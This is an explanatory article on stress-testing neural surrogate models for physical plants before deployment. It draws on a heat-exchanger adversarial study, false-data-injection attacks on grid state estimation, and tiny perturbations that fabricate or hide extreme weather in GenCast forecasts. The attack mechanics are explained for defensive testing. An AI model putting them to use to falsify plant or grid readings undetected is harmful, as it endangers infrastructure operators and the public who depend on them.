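# Black-Box Stress Testing of Neural Surrogate Models Before Deployment in Cyber-Physical Systems

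## What neural surrogates do in physical plants, and why test accuracy is not enough

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to reproduce the output of a physics simulation or a physical system. A simulation's solver, the program that works through the governing equations on a fine mesh, may need minutes or hours for a single case. A surrogate needs milliseconds, which makes it fast enough to run inside a cyber-physical system, a physical process that networked software monitors or controls, such as a power plant, an electricity grid or a wind farm. In black-box stress testing, a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs looks for inputs on which the surrogate fails, before anyone relies on it.

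Many of these networks estimate something that no instrument measures, which engineers call virtual sensing. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) describes the nuclear case, in which a network estimates flow, temperature and pressure throughout the interior from a few sensors at the inlet. Plant staff would use those estimates to judge how materials are degrading, spot anomalies, schedule maintenance and make operating decisions. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to wind power. Its network estimates the wind speed at 80 meters, roughly the hub height of a turbine, from mast readings at 10, 25 and 50 meters. Developers need the 80-meter speed to assess a site. The network's error was 4.7%, compared with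 28% for reusing the 50-meter reading.

The reactor work is still research, and Kobayashi and colleagues say it needs checks against other solvers, controlled experiments and trials of the whole monitoring loop before deployment. Other predictive models are already on sale. Vendors sell devices with built-in models that predict the dynamics of grid frequency, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. The guidance covers predictive models in general, of which surrogates are one kind, and sorts them by where they sit in a plant. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. One level up, models monitor sensor data and alert operators to early signs of trouble,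 and above that they forecast maintenance. A model's position matters for testing because a bad maintenance forecast may mean replacing a part too early, whereas a bad value inside a controller can act on the plant before anyone has looked at it.

A surrogate can also serve as the predictive part of a digital twin, a computer model of one particular plant that is kept up to date with the plant's sensor data. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (National Academies, 2024) adds to this definition that a twin informs decisions and that information flows both ways between model and plant. A solver that needs an hour per case is too slow for that exchange. For real-time prediction in nuclear twins, *Deep neural operator-driven real-time inference to enable digital twin solutions* (Kobayashi and Alam, 2024) proposes a network trained across the possible operating conditions, so that it doesn't need retraining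 each time conditions change.

### The heat-exchanger study

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* by Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) examines a heat exchanger with a single rectangular channel, representative of designs for advanced reactors. The researchers simulated it 1,546 times in ANSYS Fluent, a commercial fluid-dynamics solver. Each run took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, so running them one after another would take at least 48 days.

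The inlet velocity (4 to 5 meters per second), the inlet temperature (263 to 323 kelvin) and the peak heat flux through the wall (8 to 20 kilowatts per square meter) varied from run to run. The heat flux follows half a sine wave along the channel, and the surrogate receives it as 100 values at fixed positions. Velocity and temperature bring the total to 102 inputs. The surrogate outputs fields for pressure and the three components of velocity at 3,977 mesh points, or 15,908 numbers per prediction. An engineer could use such fields to find uneven flow, or mechanical loads from the flow, where no instrument fits.

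Roy and colleagues trained four surrogates on 1,236 of the runs and held out the other 310 for testing. A trained surrogate returns all 15,908 numbers in about 2 milliseconds, more than a million times faster than the solver. A tester can therefore generate millions of surrogate outputs, but each new Fluent solution takes most of an hour.

### How a neural operator turns a profile into a field

All four surrogates are neural operators, meaning that they map a whole input function, here the heat-flux profile, to a whole output field. The basic design is DeepONet, from the paper *DeepONet* (2019), and it consists of two networks. The branch network encodes the input function and returns a list of p numbers. The trunk network encodes a location and returns another p numbers. To predict the field at that location, DeepONet multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds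 a constant:

G(u)(y) ≈ b₁(u)·t₁(y) + b₂(u)·t₂(y) + … + bₚ(u)·tₚ(y) + c

Here u is the input function, y the location, b₁ to bₚ the branch outputs, t₁ to tₚ the trunk outputs and c the constant. *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) describes the output as a weighted sum of basic shapes over the domain, where the trunk learns the shapes and the branch learns their weights for a given input. A computer cannot take in a continuous function, so the branch receives the values of u at fixed points. Papers such as *Physics-Informed Deep Neural Operator Networks* (2022) call these points "sensors", which can mislead a plant engineer because a sampling point need not have a physical instrument.

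Suppose p is 2, the branch returns the weights 3 and −1, and c is 0.1. At one location the trunk returns 0.5 and 0.2, so the prediction is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4. At another it returns 0.1 and 0.6, so the prediction is −0.2. If a change in the heat flux at one position on the wall raises the first weight from 3 to 4, the predictions become 1.9 and −0.1. Every location uses the same weights, which the branch computes from the whole input, so a single wrong reading can distort the entire predicted field.

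A theorem supports this design by showing that a large enough network of this general kind can approximate any continuous nonlinear operator to any desired accuracy. As the DeepONet paper points out, the theorem does not cover error from imperfect training or error on inputs outside the training data, which are the errors a tester is looking for.

Each model in the study has two input branches, one for velocity and temperature and one for the heat-flux profile. The models differ mainly in how they combine their components. The table gives the clean error that Roy and colleagues report for each model, which is its mean error on the 310 held-out runs with unaltered inputs. There is some doubt about the units of these figures.

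| Model | How it forms the field | Clean error | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | Joins branch and trunk outputs end to end and feeds them to a further network | 1.34% | 1.8 ms |
| NOMAD | Multiplies branch and trunk outputs entry by entry and feeds the products to a further network | 1.28% | 2.3 ms |
| S-DeepONet | Takes DeepONet's weighted sum, with a recurrent branch that reads the 100 heat-flux values in order | 1.45% | 2.1 ms |
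| POD-DeepONet | Takes a weighted sum of 32 fixed shapes per field, extracted from the training solutions | 1.52% | 1.5 ms |

On these numbers there is little to choose between the four.

### What a tester can see, change and measure

A tester with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Suppose a toy surrogate has two inputs and its output is 2x₁ + 0.1x₂. A white-box tester can see from the coefficients 2 and 0.1 that the first input matters twenty times as much as the second. A black-box tester can learn the same thing by submitting (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which return 0, 2 and 0.1. That takes three queries, where a query is one input submitted and one output read. The same procedure would take 103 queries for the heat exchanger,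 or about a fifth of a second of computing. A real network is not linear, so the answer holds only near the input where the tester started.

These terms come from computer security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a shared vocabulary. The current version is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, which covers an earlier edition, also describes gray-box access, where someone knows, for example, a model's architecture but not its parameters.

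A clean input is an input before the test alters it, and a perturbation is the change the test makes. The toy surrogate outputs 2.1 for the clean input (1, 1). A perturbation that adds 0.2 to the first value changes the input to (1.2, 1) and the output to 2.5. The sparsity budget k is the largest number of input values a perturbation may change. With k = 3, a test of the heat exchanger may, for example, alter the inlet temperature and two heat-flux values, but must leave the other 99 inputs unchanged. Even this small budget allows 171,700 ways to pick three inputs out of 102, and the tester must also choose their new values.

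The relative L2 error measures how far one field lies from another. The size of a field, its L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The relative error is the size of the difference between the two fields divided by the size of the reference field:

relative L2 error = ‖predicted − reference‖₂ / ‖reference‖₂

If the reference values at two points are 3 and 4, the reference has size 5. A prediction of 3 and 4.5 differs from it by 0.5, so the error is 10%.

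A plant that buys a surrogate often gets only black-box access. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with the model built in and may need an internet connection to work. Producing the weights takes weeks of solver time, and anyone who has them can copy the product, so vendors have little reason to share them. Roy and colleagues treat proprietary models as a common case in industry, and partly for that reason chose a search method that needs only queries. CISA advises buyers to demand contracts that specify a product's AI features, an inventory of its software components, and a warning whenever the vendor finds signs that the model can give improper advice. A vendor could meet all of these sensible demands and still withhold the weights, but the buyer can always query the model.

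### Why a good average says little about the worst input

A clean error of 1.5% is an average, so it doesn't limit how wrong the model can be on a single input. If 309 of the 310 held-out cases had an error of 1.4% and the last had 31%, the mean would still be 1.5%. Publishing the largest error next to the mean would expose that case, and buyers should ask for it. But the largest error covers only the inputs that were tested. Even if 310 random draws produce no failures, the true failure rate among such draws could still be about 1% (the usual 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the number of draws). At that rate, a surrogate that makes thousands of predictions a day would fail tens of times a day.

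The bigger problem is that the study's runs differ in only three numbers, although the surrogate accepts 102. Every heat-flux profile in the data is half a sine wave, so the peak determines all 100 of its values. A faulty sensor might well produce a smooth profile with one value out of line, but no held-out run has such a profile, so the held-out error does not measure how the model handles one.

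Kobayashi and colleagues appear to have used the same set of 1,546 runs, but their network, also called MIMONet, is built differently. Its mean held-out error was 0.95% and its largest was 1.05%, so reporting the maximum adds almost no information here. They then ran 50 new simulations with velocity, temperature and heat flux about 15% outside the training ranges, and the largest error rose to 3.82%. Random input noise, at the strongest setting they tried, raised the typical error by about 14% in relative terms. These are good results, and the tests go beyond what many developers check. But the new simulations kept the sine-wave profile, and the random noise was spread over all the inputs rather than aimed at the harmful ones. When Roy and colleagues searched for damaging changes to at most ten inputs, the largest output changes they found ranged from 37% to 63% across their four models.

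The error measure can also hide large errors at single points, because it averages over space as well as over cases. Suppose a field equals 1 at all 3,977 points, and a prediction is exact everywhere except at one point, where it gives 2. The prediction is off by 100% at that point, but the relative L2 error is 1 divided by the square root of 3,977, or 1.6%, which is about the clean error of the four models. If that point limits the plant's safe power, an error of 1.6% doesn't show that the prediction is safe to rely on.

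Clean accuracy may not even be enough for a buyer to choose between models. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) compares virtual sensors on nine data sets from six domains, with and without common sensor failures, and finds that the models' ranking changes substantially when sensors fail. It also finds that results from any single domain are incomplete, which is a reason for some caution about the heat-exchanger study, whose results all come from one piece of equipment.

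Held-out error is still useful because it predicts everyday performance fairly well while the plant runs as it did in the training data. A surrogate that does badly on it can be rejected without further testing. In many applications of machine learning, one could also deploy a model with good average accuracy, monitor it and correct failures as they appear. This is hard in virtual sensing, where the surrogate is used because nobody can measure the quantity it predicts. An operator who receives a wrong field has no measurement to compare it with, so most of the checking has to happen before deployment.

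A stress test does that checking in sequence. The tester first decides which faults and attacks are realistic for the plant, and then which input values the plant could produce, since a damaging input matters only if it can occur. The tester next chooses a correct answer to compare the output with and a success threshold, the error above which a perturbation counts as having broken the surrogate. The tester then runs a fixed set of sensor faults, uses queries to search for the worst input within the sparsity budget, and measures which inputs the output depends on most. After that, the tester runs the surrogate in a simulated control loop to see whether its errors change what the plant does or die out before they affect it. The tester writes up the results in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and the plant's owner decides whether to repair the model, restrict its use, deploy it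 or send it back.

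## Choosing realistic attack and fault scenarios

A threat model is a short written statement of who or what could change a surrogate's inputs, which inputs it can reach, what it knows about the surrogate, how many queries it can make, and what result it seeks. These details can determine whether a surrogate passes. When Roy and colleagues let their search change any one of the 102 heat-exchanger inputs, it moved the S-DeepONet output by more than 30% in 17% of the held-out cases. When the search could change any three, it moved the output that much in 94.5% of cases. To interpret the second result, a plant owner needs to know whether anything in the plant could change those three inputs.

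The table gives three threat models for the heat exchanger. They are only examples, because the exchanger is simulated and has no wiring to inspect.

| | Attacker on the control network | Miscalibrated flow meter | Software that optimizes settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What alters the input | A person who can falsify readings | Wear, or a mistake in calibration | The plant's own optimizer |
| Inputs within reach | Those that pass through the device the attacker controls | Inlet velocity | Inlet velocity and temperature together |
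| Knowledge | Sensor types and ranges, perhaps a copy of the surrogate | None | The surrogate's output for any setting |
| Queries | Thousands on a copy, few on the live system | None | As many as time allows |
| Goal | A wrong field that looks normal | None | The best predicted performance |
| Needs an adversary | Yes | No | No |

The row on inputs within reach takes the most work because the tester must trace each input to the instrument or program that supplies it. Velocity and temperature would probably have their own sensors, but a plant is unlikely to have 100 heat-flux sensors along one channel. Its software would more likely estimate the profile from a few measurements, or from the peak alone, as the formula in the simulations does. One bad measurement would then change many of the 100 values together, and changing just one would require tampering with the software.

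### Falsified readings on a control network

Since at least March 2026, hackers whom US agencies link to Iran have disrupted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The victims include water, energy and local-government organizations. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and other agencies report that the hackers manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without alerting operators. In a few cases, this caused operational disruption and financial loss. The number of victims is unconfirmed, according to *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* by the think tank CSIS.

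Some of this falsification has also become harder to notice. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarizes research by the security team Unit 42 on one Iran-linked group. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens, and it has since moved on to faking the values operators see.

None of these accounts mentions a neural surrogate, and an attacker who can disable an alarm may have no need to fool one. Someone who controls the operators' screens can replace the surrogate's output with any field they like, so the surrogate's quality makes no difference. Its weaknesses matter when an attacker can change its inputs but not its outputs, for example when the sensor data crosses an exposed network but the surrogate runs on a protected server. They matter even more if operators use the surrogate to cross-check other readings, because an attacker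 would then have to fool it to stay hidden. A threat model should therefore also list the data that the attacker can't change.

Research on falsified readings has a longer history in power grids. A grid operator cannot measure everything, so software infers the state of the grid from meter readings and a model of the network, a process called state estimation. The software then compares each reading with the value the estimate implies, and a large mismatch suggests a bad meter. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter described how an attacker who knows the network's configuration can get false readings past this check.

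Suppose the unknown state is a single flow x, one meter measures x, and another measures a flow that is always 2x. The true readings are 10 and 20. If an attacker changes the first reading to 12, the best-fitting estimate of x is 10.4, which implies readings of 10.4 and 20.8. Both differ from the reported readings, so the software can raise an alarm. If the attacker changes the readings to 12 and 24, they fit x = 12 perfectly and there is no mismatch. In the general linear case, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, H the network model and e the noise. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings shifts the estimate by c and leaves every mismatch unchanged.

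This is why Liu and colleagues could describe introducing arbitrary errors into some of the state variables. The attack requires knowledge of H and control of every meter whose reading has to change. Mohammad (2018) argues in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* that an attacker could also profit from their own earlier bids by falsifying line-flow readings to shift electricity prices at chosen points on the grid.

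False-data injection corrupts sensor readings, so even a perfect solver with a correct network model would return a wrong estimate. Fixing this requires better protection of the sensors, not stress testing of the surrogate. A stress test can find inputs on which the surrogate's output also differs from the solver's, so that a false reading does more damage than it would with the solver.

### Tampering with observations from many sources

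Some models, such as those used in weather forecasting, depend on data that no single organization controls. On April 6, 2026, a temperature reading from a sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris rose 4°C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different figures, according to Euronews (2026). The betting site Polymarket reportedly used that sensor alone to settle bets on the temperature in Paris, and one user made almost €30,000. After a second spike later that month, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint over suspected tampering. In a statement to DL News, it cited physical findings on an instrument as well as the sensor data. The authorities were still investigating in late April, according to NPR (2026), so tampering had not been established. Tampering with the sensor would have required no knowledge of any forecasting model and no queries to one,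 and few engineers would have thought to list winning a bet as a motive.

A jump of 4°C at one sensor is fairly easy to spot. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) studies very small changes across millions of values. It targets GenCast, a Google model that forecasts global weather in 12-hour steps from the two most recent states of the atmosphere. At the resolution used in the study, each state covers 65,160 grid points and holds more than 5 million values. Weather centers build these states by combining observations, about 90% of them from satellites, with a short-range forecast.

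Imgrund and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one of roughly 100 weather satellites and wants to fabricate or hide a forecast of extreme weather. The attacker knows the model's weights, which is plausible because developers have published the weights of most leading weather models. The researchers require the perturbation to average zero for each variable and cap it at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the normal error in the short-range forecast. They consider this less than one satellite could contribute.

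The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is easy to misread as the share of measurements altered. In the experiments, the percentage is the size of the noise, which is added across the whole grid.

The researchers drew 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centers and gave each a random date in 2022. They then altered the input from two days before that date so that the model forecast extreme wind, heat or rain at the city, defined as a deviation beyond the 99th percentile. On average, this required noise of about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain. With the full 0.25% noise, the forecast wind speed rose by 30.7 meters per second, the temperature by 24.6°C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimeters. The attack could also hide real events by removing Cyclone Amphan's (2020) rain from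 the forecast for the target region and moving Hurricane Katrina's (2005) predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a weather center could notice the attacks, assuming ideal conditions for the defender, in which the natural noise is constant and its exact size is known. A standard test for excess variance detected 3.1% of the wind attacks, 3.0% of the temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. Two earlier attack methods needed far more noise, and the same test detected them at least 95% of the time in five of six cases. The test only measures the total amount of noise, so a detector that looked for spatial patterns in the perturbation might do better.

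The study's attack altered the gridded states directly, whereas a real attacker could only alter observations before the weather center combines them, and would have to keep doing so as new forecasts replaced the old ones. The main limitation for black-box testing is that the attack used gradients. The study shows that a test plan should include small, coordinated changes to distributed observations, but it is not evidence of what a search using only queries would find.

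Imgrund and colleagues doubt that a black-box attack on a live weather service is practical. The service makes one forecast every 12 hours, so 1,000 queries, a low number for such attacks, would take about 500 days. Current AI weather models need less than ten minutes per forecast on one computer, so a tester with a private copy could make 1,000 queries within a week. A test can therefore find failures that no outsider could find by querying the live service, and a test report should identify any such failures.

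### Faults and optimizers

Even without an adversary, sensors drift, stick at one value or come back from maintenance with the wrong calibration. These faults can produce the same input as an attack. For three of the four heat-exchanger models, every successful single-input perturbation that Roy and colleagues found changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. The search allowed velocities up to 4.77 meters per second. A flow meter that reads 6% too high would give the surrogate this maximum value when the true velocity is 4.5 meters per second.

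Random single-input changes within the same limits moved the output by more than 30% in at most 0.6% of cases, compared with 9% to 25% for the search. But this comparison probably understates the danger from a faulty flow meter. If the random changes were spread evenly across all 102 inputs, only about one in fifty altered velocity or temperature, whereas a faulty flow meter affects velocity every time. A fixed set of faults on named sensors is a better test of ordinary failures than random noise.

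Optimizers cause a different problem because they can unintentionally find inputs on which the surrogate is wrong. Plant software may use a surrogate to choose settings by trying many of them and keeping the one with the best predicted result. Suppose it compares 1,000 settings to find the lowest pressure drop, all of them would really give 100 pascals, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 pascals. The optimizer will choose the setting with the lowest prediction, which will typically be about 93.5 pascals. The surrogate is usually off by about 2 pascals, but it is off by about 6.5 at the one setting the plant will use.

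*Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) gives the algebra for an optimizer that tries to match a target output. Let P be the surrogate's prediction, T the target and Δ the solver's output minus the surrogate's. The true squared miss is then

‖P + Δ − T‖² = ‖P − T‖² + 2⟨P − T, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The optimizer sees only the first term. If it succeeds completely, P equals T and the first two terms vanish. The true miss is then simply the surrogate's own error at the chosen input, which can be large if that input is unlike the training data.

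This has happened in several fields. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), the optimizer produced an airfoil whose upper surface crossed its lower one when it was no longer constrained to shapes on which the surrogate was confident. For that airfoil, the solver failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and the surrogate's median error at the rest was 13%. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power transistor modules, the surrogate's predictions for the first designs chosen for low ceramic stress were too optimistic by about a quarter. These errors lay at the edges of the design space.

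Good held-out accuracy doesn't prevent this. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of components for high-frequency chips, uses "optimization illusion" for cases where the surrogate predicts an almost perfect match but the solver finds a large mismatch. A surrogate with accurate values can also have the wrong slopes, and *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) points out that such errors can create optima that the original problem does not have.

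The damage depends on the target. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), optimizing with a surrogate alone did significantly worse than optimizing with the solver when the goal was to block a band of frequencies. The surrogate-only approach had less trouble with designs that pass a band, and the paper suggests this is because such designs were more common in the design space.

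All of these are design studies, in which an engineer can check the final candidate with a solver before building anything. A controller that uses a surrogate to search for settings every few seconds can't check each result with a Fluent run of 45 minutes or more, so the risk there may well be greater. An attacker may want the largest error of any kind, but an optimizer tends to select settings that the surrogate rates as better than they are. The tester should therefore search for inputs where the surrogate predicts good performance but the solver shows poor performance, and should let all the adjustable settings vary together.

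### How realistic the heat-exchanger study is

Roy and colleagues assume that an adversary can already corrupt readings before the surrogate receives them, and they state that they did not demonstrate a full attack on a plant. The incidents in the United States make the assumption about corrupted readings credible. Three further assumptions need closer examination.

The attack in this study first assumes that the attacker can query the same model without limit. With k = 1, the search maintains 40 candidate perturbations for up to 150 generations, or about 6,000 queries. With k = 10, it maintains 400 candidates, or about 60,000 queries. One search takes between 30 seconds and 5 minutes on a private copy with a fast graphics processor. On a live system that makes one prediction per second, 6,000 queries would take 100 minutes and 60,000 almost 17 hours, and every query would put another false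 reading into the plant's data. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the surrogate, which an insider or anyone who can buy the same product might have.

A plant owner should not assume that an attacker needs the exact model to prepare a perturbation. Roy and colleagues tested each architecture's successful single-input perturbations on the other three, where they worked only 2% to 36% of the time, and took this as a sign that the weaknesses are specific to each architecture. The evidence is good for S-DeepONet, whose perturbations worked 83% of the time on S-DeepONet itself and at most 6% elsewhere. It is weak for MIMONet and NOMAD, whose perturbations passed the 30% threshold only 12.5% and 9.1% of the time on the models they came from, and more often on S-DeepONet. The percentages also look like fractions of about ten perturbations each.

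Assuming that an attacker knows the sensor types and ranges is much milder, since manuals and data sheets contain most of that information. But the search also starts from a complete clean input and tailors the perturbation to it. An attacker would have to read all 102 input values first, and the plant would have to stay near that state until the false values arrived. This is plausible for equipment that runs steadily for hours, but much less plausible during startup or a sudden change in load.

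The most important assumption is that the attacker can write to chosen channels. With a budget of k = 3, the search may pick any three of the 102 inputs, so the attacker must be able to change any of them. All but two of the inputs are heat-flux values, so perturbing three different inputs always alters at least one heat-flux value individually. If the plant's software computes the profile from its peak, someone who can only falsify sensor readings cannot alter individual heat-flux values, and S-DeepONet's 94.5% result does not apply. The single-input results are more realistic because they mostly involve velocity and temperature, which real instruments could supply. At the 30% threshold, their success rates are between 9% and 25%, and some of that change in output is legitimate because a different inlet velocity produces a different flow.

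A broad search that varies each input independently takes little compute and can reveal weaknesses that would matter if the plant later changed its instruments or software. The tester should also run a search that follows the plant's wiring, changing inputs together if they share a sensor or program and holding fixed any that the attacker can't reach. If the surrogate fails only in the broad search, the owner knows which connections to protect and can repeat the test when they change.

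## Limiting the test to inputs the plant could produce

After identifying which inputs can change, a tester decides how far to let them change. A surrogate returns a field for any 102 numbers, even if one is a temperature below absolute zero, but finding errors on such inputs doesn't help a plant owner. Testers use three kinds of limit. The loosest sets a separate range for each input. A joint constraint is stricter because it ties inputs to each other, for example by requiring neighboring heat-flux values to be close. The strictest requires the whole input to be consistent with the governing equations, the physical laws that the solver uses.

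A test input doesn't always have to be physically possible, because the plant includes its instruments and software. A broken sensor can report a heat flux that no real wall could have, and the surrogate still receives it. A faulty or falsified reading therefore only has to be a value that the sensor can report and the software will pass on. Physics does limit a setting chosen by an optimizer, because the plant then has to run at that setting.

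### What each limit costs to enforce

The search program can enforce a range without querying the surrogate by replacing any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it before submitting a candidate. Capping the overall size of the change is almost as easy. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, allows any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the size limit, and finds that the increase in error grows roughly as a power of ε. A success rate therefore means little unless the limit is stated, and a tester should try several limits.

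Neither of these limits restricts the shape of the change. *StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) shows how much that can matter. One of its surrogates solves Poisson's equation, which describes, for example, steady heat conduction with a given heat source. The surrogate receives the source as 100 values. Every source in the training data was a cubic polynomial, so four numbers determine all 100. When each value could change by up to 0.05 in scaled units, with no condition on smoothness, the error of a standard surrogate rose from 6.6% to 791%, measured against the solver's answer for the same altered input. The paper describes this limit as a conservative stress test that isn't meant to represent smooth measurement noise. The surrogate did fail, but on a kind of input that was absent from its training data and that a plant may never produce.

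Computer-security researchers encountered this problem earlier with classifiers. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reviews several attacks that limit each input separately and warns of a high risk that they generate "totally unrealistic examples". *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) provides a language for expressing linear and nonlinear relations between inputs. Its search treats satisfying these relations as one of three goals, along with fooling the classifier and keeping changes to the inputs small.

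Checking a known relation takes arithmetic but no queries. If the relation is an inequality, such as a maximum difference between neighbors, the program can discard candidates that violate it. This doesn't work for an exact relation, such as "the profile is half a sine wave", because random changes almost never satisfy one. In that case, it is better to search over the quantities that generate the input. For the heat exchanger, these are the velocity, the temperature and the peak heat flux, so the search varies three numbers instead of 102, and every candidate is valid by construction.

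Finding out what the relations are takes more work. A black-box tester may have no training data and must work from drawings, software documentation or plant records. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) presents an algorithm that extracts constraints from data, but these constraints reflect only what the data contains. If such a method were applied to the heat-exchanger simulations, it could well produce a constraint that every profile must be half a sine wave, and the test would then exclude every fault in a single heat-flux value. The same paper provides some evidence that a search can still be useful under constraints. Attacks that had to obey the constraints and could change only five randomly chosen inputs still succeeded about half the time.

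Consistency with the governing equations is the hardest limit to enforce. The tester needs the equations or the solver to check it, because the surrogate returns an output whether or not the input makes physical sense. *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections* (2025), which corrects surrogate outputs, notes that linear constraints take little computation to enforce by projection, which replaces a field with the nearest one that satisfies them. Many governing equations are nonlinear, which makes projection much harder.

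Running the solver on every candidate is too slow for the heat exchanger. At 45 minutes each, the roughly 6,000 candidates of a single-input search would take more than six months. Running it only on the best candidate from each search is feasible, since 310 test inputs take 10 to 19 days per surrogate and sparsity budget if the runs go one after another, and less on several machines.

A successful solver run also doesn't show that any heater could produce the wall heat flux profile. The user supplies that profile to the solver as a boundary condition, so Fluent would probably compute a flow for a jagged profile as well as for a smooth one. Huang and colleagues likewise require that the solver can handle their altered sources, which does remove meaningless inputs.

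### The one-standard-deviation rule

In the heat-exchanger study, Roy and colleagues let their search replace an input only with a value within one standard deviation of its mean in the training data. Altered velocities must lie between 4.25 and 4.77 meters per second, temperatures between 275.4 and 309.4 kelvin, and heat-flux values between 6.3 and 18.9 kilowatts per square meter (kW/m²). They conclude that all altered inputs lie within the convex hull of the training data and would pass standard anomaly checks. They also describe the perturbations as respecting conservation laws, but the search enforces only the ranges.

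For velocity and temperature, the rule is safe but may be too strict. It allows only values within the exchanger's operating ranges, and it excludes 48% of the velocity range and 43% of the temperature range. The study may therefore understate the effect of a bad reading. Roy and colleagues expect that a limit of two or three standard deviations would raise the success rates. The rule also requires the training mean and standard deviation, which a buyer with only black-box access may not have. Such a buyer could use the operating ranges from the manual instead.

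For the heat flux, the rule fails because it applies one mean and one standard deviation to all 100 positions. The stated profile is

q(z) = q_max · sin(πz/H)

where z is the distance along the channel, H the channel's length and q_max the peak, which lies between 8 and 20 kW/m². The sine is zero at both ends, so the end values are 0 in every run. If the search alters an end value, the rule requires the new value to be at least 6.3. Take q_max = 14, the middle of the range, and 100 evenly spaced points. The clean profile begins 0, 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and climbs smoothly to 14. The altered profile begins 6.3 or higher, then drops to 0.44 and climbs from there.

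A simple alarm for jumps of more than 0.64 kW/m² between neighboring values would catch this spike. It would never go off on the training data, because neighboring values in a clean profile never differ by more than that, even with the highest peak. The problem extends beyond the two end points. With q_max = 14, the 15 values nearest each end are all below 6.3, and altering any of them forces a jump upward. This matters for the results because, at k = 3, the successful perturbations of S-DeepONet cluster at the last three positions of the profile. The changes there reach about two standard deviations, since the rule limits the new value, not the size of the change.

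The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The equal average of two half sines with peaks 8 and 20 is a half sine with peak 14. Any other weighted average is also a half sine, so the hull of all these profiles is a line segment from the lowest profile to the highest. On that segment, all 100 values rise and fall in fixed proportion. Changing only one value, even slightly, breaks that proportion and moves the profile outside the hull.

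Velocity and temperature vary independently, so including them turns the hull from a segment into a three-dimensional box. A perturbation that alters only velocity, temperature or both stays in the box, and the study's claim is essentially correct for such perturbations. They account for most of the successful single-input perturbations, even on S-DeepONet (79%), but for at most 0.5% of the successful perturbations on any model when k is 3 or more. If the profiles follow the stated formula, nearly all successful perturbations that alter any other input lie outside the hull.

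There is some reason to doubt that the training profiles follow the half-sine formula. The average peak is 14 and the average height of a half sine is about 0.64 of its peak, so the mean heat flux should be about 8.9 kW/m². The paper reports 12.6. It also reports a standard deviation of 6.3, while the formula implies about 5.0, and the highest training value works out to roughly 21.4, above the stated maximum of 20. Anyone with the data could settle this by plotting a few profiles. The argument about the hull depends on the formula, but the argument about the spike is less sensitive to these numbers. With a mean of 8.9 and a standard deviation of 5.0, an altered end value would lie between about 4 and 14, still far above its neighbor at 0.44.

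Separate statistics for each position would make the allowed range exactly 0 at the ends, 0.44 ± 0.11 at the next point and 14 ± 3.5 in the middle. This would remove the spikes at the ends but still permit one of 3.5 kW/m² in the middle, because each range applies regardless of the values at neighboring positions. Ruling out that spike requires a joint constraint across positions.

### Whether input checks would notice

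Many anomaly checks do look at inputs jointly. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is, given how the values normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the input, μ the mean, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how closely each pair moves together. If the inputs are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squared distances from their means, measured in standard deviations. Roy and colleagues rely on this when they reason that each altered value contributes at most 1, because it is within one standard deviation of its mean. Ten altered values would contribute at most 10, which is little for an input with 102 values.

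The reasoning fails when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two inputs have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99. If both equal 1, D² is about 1. If one equals 1 and the other −1, D² is 200, although each value is still one standard deviation from its mean. According to the study's bound, D² would be no more than 2 in either case. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag any D² above 9.2, so it would flag only the second case.

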